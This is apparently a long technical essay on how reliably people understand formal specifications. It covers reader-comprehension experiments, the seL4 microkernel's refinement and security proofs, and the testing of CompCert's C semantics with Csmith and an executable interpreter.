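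At these rates, a single reader's approval is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If half of a set of assertions are correct, one the reader approves has about a 59% chance of being correct. If 90% are correct, approval raises the chance only to 93%.

Readers' confidence isn't much help in spotting their mistakes either. The programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the first capture-the-flag study, the 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. That is a small group, but a planner should be wary of letting trained reviewers use their own confidence to decide which definitions need a second reader.

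Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud. When they looked for an input on which an assertion would fail, they were usually trying to confirm an error they already suspected. This may explain why readers accept a faulty assertion that looks plausible, since nothing prompts them to test it.

All of these incorrect assertions rejected some correct result. A missing requirement instead lets incorrect results through. To see whether people notice such gaps, Kaufman and colleagues also asked participants to rate how completely each assertion described its function. The ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with an independent measure of how many bugs each assertion could catch. They take this as a sign that programmers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones, but the correlation is too weak to rely on when reviewing a particular assertion.

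### Misreadings that come from everyday habits

Some misreadings come from habits that serve people well in ordinary language. Vinter and colleagues found that many of the wrong inferences people draw from everyday sentences also occur when the logic is explicit. Siu and colleagues, who summarise this research, describe one such habit, called matching bias, in computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. Readers with this bias treat a case as relevant if its wording matches the rule. Given the rule "if the valve is open, the pump is running", they check the states where the valve is open or the pump is running, but may overlook those where the pump is stopped. The rule is broken only when the valve is open and the pump is stopped.

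Specifications of familiar things also led people to reason informally about the things themselves. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that modest training is enough to understand specifications and that the earlier findings on Z don't necessarily hold. Their 25 students had about two months of training in Z and no time pressure. The students answered 83% of questions about a single "if … then" correctly, and 66% when one "if … then" contained another. The conclusion may be fair as a judgment of the course, but getting one question in six wrong about a single "if … then" is still a high error rate for a reviewer.

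The students' lowest score, 63%, was on incomplete operations. In Z, if an operation doesn't specify a variable's new value, the variable may take any value. An operation that updates a customer's address but doesn't constrain the balance therefore permits any new balance. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read such operations like programs, in which a variable keeps its value until something changes it. This mistake is dangerous in a review because the reader assumes the missing requirement without noticing that it is missing.

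Greenman and colleagues observed the same assumption among students who wrote formulas in linear temporal logic about a panel of lights. Some assumed that a light would stay as it was unless the formula changed it. Other misconceptions concerned the basic words of the language:

- "Red until green" requires green to come on eventually. Half of the 57 students in one round, and 9 of 11 in a later one, showed signs of thinking that red could stay on forever instead.
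- "If red is on, then red is on three steps later" applies only to the first moment unless the formula begins with "always". Several readers, including researchers, took it to apply at every moment.
- "Whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the one after" does not require red ever to come on. Eight answers described it as a light that blinks forever.

The last mistake is like overlooking the empty list in the sorting specification, because in both the reader misses the case where nothing happens.

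Students translating short formulas into English were wrong 23% of the time in the first of these rounds and 24% in the second. The 29 researchers who took the survey, all of whom had seen the logic before, were wrong 15% of the time. Writing formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for both groups of students and 28% for the researchers. Deciding whether a particular sequence satisfied a formula was easier, with misconceptions in 64 of 513 answers from the first group of students and 4 of 116 from the researchers.

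Replacing symbols with English removes some of these problems and introduces others. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, examined HanforPL, which consists of English sentence patterns with exact meanings, such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". The study analysed the answers of 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, to 68 yes-or-no questions about whether a timing diagram satisfied a sentence. People with no training in the language were right 75% of the time and those with some training 79%, which is not a significant difference. The survey deliberately included many difficult phrases. On the simplest pattern, which means that R holds at all times, people were right 99% of the time.

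Experience in formal logic mattered more, with a correlation of 0.65 between self-rated experience and score, but it didn't help with every phrase. Some requirements begin "once R becomes satisfied". Under the formal meaning, R has to change from false to true, so the requirement doesn't apply if R is true from the start. Only 11% to 17% of people answered the four questions about this correctly, and those trained in logic did little better.

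On a yes-or-no question, a score that low means nearly everyone chose the same wrong meaning. Shared misreadings like this one make an estimate based on two reviewers' lists too low. The language is arguably at fault here, and Henkel and colleagues planned to reword several patterns.

### Whether better notation helps

Readers prefer some notations, but the evidence that they understand those notations better is weaker. In the first capture-the-flag study, participants saw specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between formats.

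Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, compared notations for state machines, which describe a system as a set of states and the conditions for moving between them. The participants were twelve graduate students, half in computer science and half in aeronautics. One specification gave the conditions for an aircraft's speed modes in four forms: English, logical formulas, circuit diagrams and tables. Nine participants found the tables most readable, and seven ranked the formulas last. But they generally answered the questions very well with all four forms, so the evidence in favor of tables is mainly the participants' preference. Four people made mistakes when editing the formulas, mostly with brackets.

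In another part of the experiment, participants read a version in which related states were grouped so that they could share transitions. All twelve said it was easier to read than the ungrouped version, but half of them misread it without noticing, making errors they had not made with the ungrouped one. A review team that chooses a notation by asking its members which they like could easily pick one that they misread.

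Zimmerman and colleagues also tested named conditions, which work much like the definitions in the bank's specification. When they could choose, eleven of the twelve students used the version with every condition written out to answer questions, but eleven found the version with names easier to edit. Names may therefore suit authors better than reviewers, at least in a text short enough to do without them.

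In the experiment with Python programmers, explaining assertions with English comments gave no overall benefit, even when the comments matched the assertions exactly. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to significantly lower accuracy than exact comments did, and made people more confident than having no comment. A reader may check the comment against the function and assume that the assertion matches the comment.

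Some results are more encouraging. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues had 215 people write rules for business processes, and those who used sentence patterns made fewer mistakes than those who used linear temporal logic or an event-processing language. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used an interface to ask formal questions about how an agent drives among other cars. They could mostly form the questions and understand the results, though some ignored the constraints. Those tasks involved describing a behaviour, which is easier than checking that a specification excludes every bad one.

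Opinion surveys are a poor substitute for comprehension tests. *SpecSyn* (2026) presents a tool that writes specifications with a language model. In its survey, 17 trained graduate students rated how well specifications helped them understand programs, and the tool's specifications scored about as well as the reference ones. But the ratings don't show whether the students could have found an error in either.

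### Whether the results imply a maximum size

The main reading experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Text | Question | Correct | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | 17–49 symbols | Does every permitted plan win? | 45% | 33% |
| Hurley and colleagues | 43–97 symbols | Does every permitted plan win? | 65% | 50% |
| Kaufman and colleagues, correct assertions | one line | Is the assertion correct? | 74% | 50% |
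| Kaufman and colleagues, incorrect assertions | one line | Is the assertion correct? | 49% | 50% |
| Henkel and colleagues | one sentence | Does this behaviour satisfy it? | 76% | 50% |

The twelve students did well on about 40 lines of logical formulas describing the aircraft speed modes, while the Python programmers failed to reject half of the incorrect one-line assertions, so length doesn't explain these differences. The students did well because most questions concerned one set of conditions at a time. To judge an assertion, the programmers had to consider every possible input.

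Neither capture-the-flag study found a significant effect of symbol count or nesting depth, but this is weak evidence that length doesn't matter. In the first study, people scored so close to chance that longer specifications could hardly have lowered their scores much, and the longest specification had only about three times as many symbols as the shortest. Siu and colleagues noticed a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex specifications, and thought stronger influences might have hidden the effect.

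People who fail on 50 symbols won't necessarily fail on 5,000 lines, because a reader's mistakes aren't independent. If they were, a reader who misread each short formula 15% of the time, like the researchers who translated temporal logic, would have about a 20% chance of getting ten formulas right and almost no chance of getting a hundred right. But someone who misunderstands "until" will probably misread it throughout, while someone who has learned it properly will usually get it right. A short test of known misconceptions, such as the one Greenman and colleagues published, could therefore improve a long review considerably.

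The experiments also differ from real reviews in ways that probably made people do worse. Most participants were not experts in formal methods. They were new to the system, worked alone, and in most cases could not run the specification or use a tool to find a counterexample. But the games had simple, explicit rules for winning, whereas real reviewers often have to work out what people want.

Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. The Python programmers spent about two minutes on each one-line assertion, including the time to read the function. That is fewer than 30 assertions an hour, well below the 100 lines an hour suggested as a starting point for planning. If anything, this is a reason to start at a slower pace, at least for lines as dense as these.

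None of this gives a maximum size in lines. To find one, researchers would have to increase the length from perhaps ten lines to several thousand while keeping the type of question and the readers' expertise the same. They would also have to plant errors and omissions at every length, and give experienced reviewers days and their usual tools. None of these experiments did this. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a plan to compare five specifications, each written in the proof assistant Lean, in a second formal language and in ordinary mathematical notation. This could help separate a language's readability from the reader's familiarity with it, but the five specifications cover small, separate properties, such as a router's access rules, so the comparison would not show how understanding changes with length.

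## Checking a specification by proving its consequences: the seL4 kernel

The abstract specification of the seL4 kernel has 4,900 lines, over a hundred times as many as the aircraft formulas that Zimmerman and colleagues gave to twelve students. Its developers found many of its errors by trying to prove that a more detailed description agreed with the specification, rather than relying on reading. They later tried to prove that the specification described a secure system.

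A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can affect everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it leaves device drivers, file systems and most other services to ordinary programs. The kernel itself switches between running programs (more exactly, threads), passes messages between them, and controls which memory each can use. A program can act on a piece of memory, a thread or a message channel only if it holds a capability, a token that grants particular rights to one object. *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (Heiser, 2026) gives the kernel's size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system. seL4 runs in some of the electric cars NIO has sold since 2024.

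### Three descriptions of one kernel

The developers described the kernel at three levels of detail and joined them with two refinement proofs. These are the sizes that Klein and colleagues gave in 2009:

| Description | Lines as written | Lines in Isabelle | Proof linking it to the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4,900 | none |
| Executable specification | 5,700 | 13,000 | 110,000 lines |
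| C code | 8,700 | 15,000 | 55,000 lines |

Including libraries and automatically generated parts, the proof came to 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts that at roughly 3,500 printed pages. At the same density, the abstract specification would fill about 86 pages.

The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does, in terms of sets, lists, trees and functions. The executable specification, which describes how the kernel carries out those requests, began as a working prototype that the team wrote in Haskell and translated into Isabelle automatically. They then wrote the C code by hand.

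Klein and colleagues point out that the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code when both are in Isabelle. But a reviewer who can read C would read the original 8,700 lines, and the specification is more than half as long as those. It can't be much shorter, because it covers exactly how programs must encode their requests and which errors they get back.

The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows what the abstract level leaves out. In simplified form, its abstract description is:

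```
schedule  =  either  switch to any thread that is ready to run
             or      switch to the idle thread
```

Suppose threads A and B are ready, A has the higher priority, and C is waiting for a message. The abstract specification allows the kernel to run A, B or the idle thread, which has no work to do, but not C. The executable specification searches the priorities from the highest down and takes the first ready thread, so it allows only A.

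The open choice keeps the description short and lets the developers change the scheduling rule without changing the abstract specification. But it also makes the description so weak that a kernel could satisfy it by always running the idle thread, as Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test shows. Someone who needs to know that urgent work runs first has to read the executable specification.

### Errors that came out through proof

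The abstract specification took about four person-months to write, the prototype about two person-years, and the C code about two person-months. The proofs took about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went to the parts specific to seL4 and 9 to general tools and libraries.

While proving that the executable specification refined the abstract one, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half dealt with bugs in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. Typical bugs were missing checks on what user programs passed to the kernel, side effects in the middle of an operation, and assumptions that did not always hold.

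The second proof compared the C code with the executable specification and exposed 144 defects in the code. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already turned up 16 others. Most of the 144 were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, or places where nobody had updated the code after the specification changed. Many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole, but none came from a flawed algorithm, because the team had corrected the algorithms during the first proof.

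The 144 errors were in the code. The bugs behind the earlier changes were in the specifications or the design, but not all of them were cases where a specification required something nobody wanted. A refinement proof compares two descriptions and cannot be completed where they disagree, so someone has to decide which is wrong. If both describe the same unwanted behaviour, the proof can still succeed.

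The second proof revealed the clearest specification errors. It led the team to add to the specifications 34 limits that users needed to know about, such as the maximum size of address space identifiers. Until then, someone relying on the specifications could have expected the kernel to accept values that it would reject.

These counts give a planner some idea of how many errors to expect. If half of the 300 changes to the abstract specification fixed bugs, there was about one bug for every 33 lines of the final text, even though experts wrote it. The counts don't show how many of the errors a careful reader would have found.

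### Starting from a short theorem

By 2009 the team had shown that the code did what the specification described, but not that the specification described a secure kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, write that reading the abstract specification is not enough to convince oneself that the kernel it describes is secure. They instead stated the security properties separately and proved that the specification had them.

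The first property was integrity, which means that a program cannot change anything without authority. In a car, for example, one program might handle the network while another controls the brakes. The network program may send the brake program messages through a channel, but it must not change the brake program's memory.

To state this formally, someone first divides the system into labelled parts and writes a policy, which lists the rights between them. Here the policy has three labels, and it allows the network program to send to the channel and the brake program to receive from it. One label can cover thousands of kernel objects, so a policy is usually far smaller than the kernel's records of who holds which capability.

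Next come two definitions. A state of the kernel *matches* a policy if no program has more authority than the policy gives to its label. A change is *authorised* if the policy allows the running program to cause it. Suppose the network program makes a request to the kernel. Write p for the policy, s for the state before the request and s′ for the state after it. Leaving out some side conditions, the theorems are:

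> integrity:  matches(p, s) → authorised(p, s, s′)
>
> authority confinement:  matches(p, s) → matches(p, s′)

The first line means that the request can change only what the policy allows. The second means that the new state still matches the policy, so the first line also applies to every later request.

The team proved both statements about the abstract specification, and the refinement proofs imply that they also hold for the C code. This took 7.4 person-months, which Klein and colleagues estimate was at most a tenth of the effort a direct proof about the code would have needed.

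A reviewer who wants to know whether the network program can overwrite the brake program's memory can now start from these two lines and check the definitions behind them. For example, the network program has no capability for the brake program's thread, but if that thread is waiting for a message, sending one wakes it and so changes its state. The definition of *authorised* therefore has to permit this effect, and the reviewer should ask whether that is acceptable. The reviewer also needs to know how the abstract specification represents the kernel's state, but can mostly rely on the proof for what each operation does to that state, which is the part that makes the specification so hard to judge as a whole.

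However, the short theorems cover much less than the full specification. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, describes integrity as an upper bound on what a program can write, and authority confinement as an upper bound on how authority can change. A kernel that ignored every request would satisfy both, so neither theorem guarantees that messages arrive.

### Consequences that surprised the experts

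Confidentiality, the property that a program cannot learn what it has no right to read, was harder to state because a program can learn something without visibly changing anything. The definition compares two runs whose starting states look the same to the network program but may differ in the brake program's private data. After each step, the two resulting states must still look the same to the network program.

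The original abstract specification could not have this property, because it left choices open. Suppose a specification allows an operation to return either 0 or 1. A program that returns the value of a secret bit satisfies that specification but reveals the secret. The team therefore made a second version that fixed every choice user programs could notice. It also changed the scheduler to run isolated groups of programs, called partitions, in a fixed rotation, so that no partition can signal to another by influencing which one runs next.

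Klein and colleagues report that this work uncovered many channels through which information could pass, some of which surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years. For example, one partition could detect when another destroyed an object that they shared. The researchers do not count these channels as defects in the code, since a general-purpose kernel may reasonably allow them. But understanding a specification includes being able to predict its consequences, and these experts had failed to predict some important ones.

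Reviewing the specification this way took far more work than reading it would. The confidentiality work took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of which went on fixing the open choices and repairing earlier proofs. Adding the integrity work brings the total to about 48 person-months, or some 7,000 hours at 150 working hours a month. The reading plan for a specification of this size came to 200 hours. The proofs gave far more assurance about security than any reading could, and with AI tools they would probably take much less work today.

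### What the short theorems still depend on

The integrity theorem allows a program to change anything under its own label. If the network program and the brake program share a label, the theorem remains true but doesn't protect the brakes from the network program. The theorem also doesn't restrict components that the policy allows to hand out capabilities or control other parts of the system. Somebody has to check separately that those components don't abuse their authority.

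Besides the rule that devices must not write to memory directly, confidentiality requires a particular configuration:

- Interrupts from devices other than the timer must be off, so drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention.
- No partition may have the authority to destroy something that it shares with another.
- The system must start in a state that matches the policy.

For the last condition, the team created capDL, a language in which developers describe the starting state they want. The team also proved that the design of a start-up program produces that state, though in 2014 it had not yet proved that the program's C code followed the design. A reviewer can check conditions like these for a given product, and a benefit of the proof is that it forced the team to write them down.

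Omissions from the hardware model are harder to check. The model does not include time, so the theorem can hold even when data leaks through timing. If the network program and the brake program share a processor cache, the network program may be able to time its own memory accesses and work out which data the brake program has used. Heiser confirms that the verification still could not rule out such leaks in 2026, although work on them was under way.

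The confidentiality proof does expose some gaps in the model. If the kernel reads hardware state that the model omits, and the value reaches a user program, the value appears in the proof as an unexplained choice. But the proof does not reveal omitted state that the kernel never touches, even though two programs might use it to communicate. This is the same problem as the missing requirement in the sorting function.

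A model can also be wrong about something it does include. The seL4 model assumes that an interrupt never arrives while the kernel has blocked it, but on one development board the team often saw such interrupts. According to the model, code that handles them can never run, so a developer who trusted the model could have deleted code that the board needed.

Readers may also assume that a theorem covers more than it does. Abhishek had been reading the 2009 paper for some time when he wrote to the developers' mailing list about it. He had expected the abstract model to describe how user programs behave, but it lets a user program make any change to the memory and registers it can access, so that the proof covers malicious programs as well as correct ones. He asked whether the refinement theorem therefore allowed the kernel to corrupt a user program's state.

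### The objection that the code has the specification's bugs

In 2009, Klein and colleagues wrote that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They agreed, but replied that the specification is shorter than the code and uses simpler concepts, and that the proof rules out whole classes of bugs.

The point about classes of bugs is convincing. The proof shows that the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and never writes past the end of a buffer, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. People can tell that they want these properties without reading the specification closely. The point about length is weaker, because people often misjudge even specifications of a few lines.

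In 2014 they gave a better answer, saying that the best way to reduce the risk is to state the users' requirements formally and prove that the specification meets them. A cynic can raise the same objection to the formal requirements, and Heiser accepts that no proof can fully settle it.

Still, the second layer makes errors less likely to go unnoticed. If the abstract specification had let the network program overwrite the brake program's memory, the integrity proof would have failed, unless the definition of *authorised* contained a matching mistake. The bank's proof missed the problem with uncleared cheques because the check and the guarantee used the same definition. seL4 defines what a policy authorises separately from what the operations do, which makes a shared mistake less likely, but still possible because some of the same people worked on both.

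### A small change with a large effect

After finishing the first refinement proof, the team added reply capabilities. When one program sends a request to another and waits for the answer, the kernel gives the receiver a capability to reply once, then deletes it. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

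The extra work came from the kernel's invariants, which are properties that must hold before and after every operation. The team had proved more than 150 of them across the specifications. Creating and deleting capabilities is safe only when many conditions hold, and the kernel had previously done both only in a few carefully restricted places. Now it also did them in the middle of sending messages, so the team had to prove those conditions in many new places. Some of the conditions were false there, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change the invariants, and then prove each changed invariant again for the whole kernel.

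Other changes show how poorly the size of a change predicts this work:

| Change | Size | Work to verify again |
|---|---|---|
| A call that combines several existing calls | one day to design and write | less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype changed, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the earlier effort |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year, 17% of the original effort |

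Relative to the amount of code involved, adding reply capabilities took at least five times as much work as adding interrupts and address spaces, which was a much larger change.

Fagan's 5% rule for repeating an inspection could therefore miss the most important cases. Even reviewing the dependency closure may not be enough, because an invariant can link parts of the system that never refer to each other. In seL4, for example, a thread must be waiting for a reply if a reply capability for it exists anywhere in memory. When a change breaks an invariant like this, the proof assistant rejects the old proof, which shows the team where to look. A reviewer who only reads the specification has to remember the invariant and realise that the change affects it.

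### The specification since 2009

The proofs have grown far more than the kernel. By 2014 there were 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications, and Heiser now puts the proofs at well over a million lines. Published totals like these do not show how long the abstract specification is now. The specification has certainly gained material, since seL4's source repository had separate parts for five processor configurations in July 2025 and developers were still adding features. A reviewer interested in only one configuration can skip the parts for the other four.

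According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. This record is little evidence that the specification is free of errors, because a functional correctness defect is a disagreement between the code and the specification. A kernel that correctly implemented a flawed specification would have the same record.

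People have found defects in the parts that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* describes one that could crash the kernel and break the isolation between programs. It had been present since version 4.0.0, but affected only unverified configurations for running virtual machines on x86 processors. In a 2015 exchange on the developers' mailing list, Thomas Sewell recalled a smaller mistake that the team found after the verification. Somebody had copied a check incorrectly from the prototype into the C code, so the debugging version of the kernel could stop when nothing was wrong. The team had proved that the checks in the prototype never failed, but hadn't proved this for the copies in C.

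The best candidates for specification errors are behaviours listed as caveats in seL4's own documentation. One caveat affects address spaces, the private views of memory that the kernel gives to programs. Suppose a program holds a capability for a page of memory in one address space, and somebody deletes that address space and creates a new one with the same identifier, perhaps for a program that should be isolated from the first. The old capability can still remove that page from the new address space. According to the documentation, users should cancel such capabilities first, because the kernel won't do it for them.

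On a verified configuration, the code does nothing that the specification forbids, so the specification must allow this behaviour. Whether this is a specification error depends on what users were entitled to expect, and the developers evidently thought that some users would expect different behaviour.

A more recent case concerns the floating-point unit, the part of a processor that calculates with fractional numbers. Threads could switch on their own access to it, but the change took effect only when the kernel next scheduled the thread. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a fix for this delay. If any verified configuration had the delay, its specification must have allowed it, and the proof gave no reason to question it.

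The developers still test verified code, partly to find problems of this kind. The Foundation describes this as testing the specification, because the tests show whether the kernel's interface does what its developers intended.

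## Checking a specification by running it: CompCert and processor manuals

The seL4 team could state in two lines what it wanted from a secure kernel, then prove that the specification had that property. Nobody can do the same for C, because many of its rules are conventions and no short theorem implies them all. But programmers know the correct results of many C programs. If a specification of C is executable, people can run those programs on it and compare the results, even if they could not have judged the rules by reading them.

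### A one-sentence theorem about two languages

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a compiler for a large part of C, and its developers wrote most of it in Coq and proved that part correct. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes the version of 2009, which produced code for PowerPC processors. Its main theorem covers every source program S, compiled program T and behaviour B:

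> if the compiler turns S into T, and S has behaviour B, and B is not an error, then T has behaviour B

A behaviour is the program's inputs and outputs in order, plus whether the program stops, runs forever or reaches an error such as reading past the end of an array.

Most readers would accept this sentence within a minute. But "S has behaviour B" depends on a formal definition of C, and "T has behaviour B" depends on a formal definition of the processor's instructions. Both are in the theorem's dependency closure. These are the approximate sizes of the parts in 2009:

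| Part | Lines of Coq |
|---|---|
| Definitions of all the languages involved | 4,200 |
| The compiler's algorithms | 5,900 |
| Correctness proofs | 31,900 |
| Shared material, such as computer arithmetic and the model of memory | another 10,000 |

The definition of the source language, a simplified C called Clight, is 1,100 lines long. CompCert translates in 14 steps through eight intermediate languages, each defined in 300 to 600 lines, but a reviewer can skip those definitions because the theorem covers only the first and last languages. If the definition of the last language, PowerPC, is about as long as that of an intermediate language, the Clight and PowerPC definitions total about 1,400 to 1,700 lines. At 100 lines an hour, reading them would take 14 to 17 hours, plus time for the definitions of arithmetic and memory.

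The theorem is weaker than it looks in two ways. First, Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program would satisfy it, so somebody has to check separately that CompCert accepts useful programs. Second, the definition of C may have no rule for some legitimate operation. A program that uses the operation then gets stuck, which counts as an error, and the theorem lets the compiler produce anything. This weakness is harder to notice because a missing rule doesn't make any proof fail.

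Leroy thought perhaps the most delicate issue was whether the formal definitions matched real practice. He suggested checking this with expert review, tests on executable versions of the definitions, and proofs that connect them to definitions other people have written.

### Where CompCert has gone wrong

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines each part of CompCert that people have to trust. It also covers two extended versions of the compiler, including CompCert-KVX, which adds optimisations and supports another processor.

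The first of these parts turns the text of a program into the formal object that the theorem is about. Some of this code is verified, but much of it is not. Monniaux and Boulmé report two errors in it, both in rare cases. In one, a program had a global array `t` of three bytes. A function then declared its own `t` of four bytes and, on the same line, a second array with the size of `t`. The C standard requires four bytes for the second array, but CompCert gave it three because it used the size of the global `t`.

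One known problem remained in the definition of C. C lets programs store small values in a few bits of a larger word. If a program set only those bits, the definition treated the whole word as undefined, including the bits that had been set. The compiler could therefore have replaced a valid value with an arbitrary one, although no step in the compiler was known to do this.

For some difficult tasks, such as deciding which values to keep in the processor's registers, CompCert calls ordinary unverified code. Verified code then checks the result and stops the compilation if it is wrong. A subtle risk remains because Coq treats the unverified code as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input, whereas real code can store data between calls and return different outputs. Monniaux and Boulmé found no errors caused by this mismatch or by the tool that turns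 Coq definitions into a running program. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but they think it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally prove a false theorem about CompCert.

Most errors were at the other end of the compiler, where unverified code turns the compiler's result into text for the assembler, the program that produces the final machine code. For one rarely used instruction, CompCert printed the arguments in the wrong order. Another error involved a "pseudo-instruction", which stands for several real instructions. The code for this one, which copies a block of memory, tested incorrectly which registers overlapped, so CompCert silently produced incorrect programs on four kinds of processor.

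The formal model of the processors also had errors. Pseudo-instructions use some registers as scratch space, and the specification has to list the registers they overwrite. On three kinds of processor, these lists were incomplete. This apparently did no harm, because the compiler never kept anything important in the missing registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that relied on one of them and proved the new compiler correct, even though it produced wrong code.

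CompCert-KVX modeled "speculative" loads incorrectly. According to the processor's manual, a speculative load from an invalid address returns 0. The developers copied this rule faithfully but misunderstood which addresses it covered. They applied it to every address that was invalid in CompCert's memory model, including one just past the end of an array. Such an address may be valid on the processor, in which case the load returns whatever is stored there.

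Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that none of the problems they found were in the verified parts. They suggest that researchers worry too much about Coq and its program generator, and too little about systematic tests of the printing code and the processor models. That seems right, though the models probably contain more errors than people have found. Tests can catch the bad programs that a printer error produces, but an incomplete list of registers may have no visible effect for years.

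### Millions of random programs

The best-known test of CompCert was done without reading its specification. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

This works only if the program has one correct result. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, which means a compiler may do anything with them, and it allows several interpretations of others. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to avoid both. It makes some checks while generating the program and puts others into the program itself. For example, shifting the bits of a 32-bit number by 40 places is undefined, so the generated program tests the shift distance first and leaves the number unchanged if the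 distance is too large. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number that summarises what the program computed.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, which were reported to compiler developers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

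The tests exposed several errors in CompCert's unverified parts. In one case, CompCert produced a memory offset too large for the PowerPC instruction, and the assembler rejected it. In about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, the team found no errors in the "middle end", where compilers do most of their optimisation, although every other compiler tested had some there. According to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), this was a striking result.

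Regehr, who had worked on Csmith, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1. He found no wrong code from either. If each test is an independent sample, each version's failure rate on such programs is probably below about three in a million. But with their optimisers off, GCC failed only once in the first million programs and Clang never failed. CompCert's advantage was that its code ran faster than their unoptimised code. Regehr expected both to fail a few times in a million programs with their optimisers on.

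Leroy replied that Csmith had also helped him find many missing cases after he added 64-bit integers. In these cases, the compiler stopped with an internal error, which the correctness theorem allows.

Random tests leave much unchecked. *Paper Reading* (jifengwu2k, 2022) lists features that Csmith did not generate, including strings, floating-point numbers, recursion and function pointers. The random programs also exercised little of the code in GCC and LLVM that the compilers' own tests had missed. These tests compared compilers with each other, so they could reveal an error in CompCert's definition of C only if the error also caused the compiler to misbehave.

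### Turning rules into an interpreter

In *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, Campbell (2012) tested the definition directly by turning it into an interpreter that runs C programs one step at a time. He worked with CompCert 1.8.2, whose source language was closer to ordinary C than Clight was.

The definition consists of rules for single steps. In C, `c ? a : b` means "a if c is true, otherwise b", and the definition had these two rules for it, in simplified form:

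```
c ? a : b  →  a    if c is true,  and a has the type of the whole expression
c ? a : b  →  b    if c is false, and b has the type of the whole expression
```

Rules like these describe which steps are allowed, but a computer can't run them directly. Campbell wrote a function that takes an expression, works out whether c is true, selects a or b, and checks its type. It returns either the next expression or an error message.

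The order of evaluation was harder. If x is 0, the expression `x + (x = 1)` gives 1 when the program reads the left-hand x first, and 2 when it carries out the assignment first. CompCert's definition allows both. Campbell's interpreter therefore takes an extra input, a strategy that selects which part of the expression to evaluate next.

He then proved in Coq that the interpreter and the rules agree. The rules allow every step the interpreter takes. For every step the rules allow, some strategy makes the interpreter take it, except for calls to certain outside functions. So if a valid test program gets stuck, the error is in the original rules or in the unverified code around the interpreter, such as the parser, and not in the translation of the rules into the interpreter.

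Campbell found these errors in the definition of C:

| Test | What the definition got wrong | Compiler's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A short program that calls a function through a pointer | rejected a legitimate call | correct |
| Csmith's support code | rejected `c ? a : b` when a and b had different types | wrong in some cases |
| Test suite of the GCC compiler | lacked some type conversions, and did not set global variables to zero | correct |

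In the cases where the compiler behaved correctly, nobody had proved that it would. The theorem simply didn't apply to those programs.

The second error was a missing type conversion in the rules. Csmith's code had an 8-bit integer a and a 32-bit integer b, which the C standard requires the program to convert to a common type. The compiler still gave the right answer because it handles both integers as 32-bit words. Campbell realised that this would not work for types with different representations, so he tried an integer and a floating-point number, and CompCert failed to compile the program.

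This error was in the verified part of the compiler, so it is an exception to Monniaux and Boulmé's later conclusion. The proof did not expose it because the definition of C contained the same mistake. The two faulty rules are short enough to read in a minute, and the people who wrote them and proved theorems about them knew C very well.

The error came from the hand-written code that surrounds Csmith's random programs, which revealed nothing new themselves. GCC's hand-written tests, many of which target unusual features of C, exposed most of the other errors. They also exposed errors in the parser and a limitation that Campbell could not find in CompCert's documentation. The C standard allows a program to compare pointers when one of them points just past the end of an array, but CompCert's definition gave such comparisons no meaning.

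Campbell also added temporary corrections outside the formal definition, so that after finding an error he could keep testing without first repairing the rules, the compiler and the proofs. Without these corrections, a common error would have stopped many test programs before they tested anything else. Leroy later added an interpreter similar to Campbell's to CompCert itself.

### Arm's processor specification

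CompCert's processor models cover only the instructions the compiler uses. A complete specification of a modern processor is far larger. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project at the processor designer Arm to make its official manuals executable. Version v8-A is for phones and similar computers, and v8-M is for small processors in devices such as sensors.

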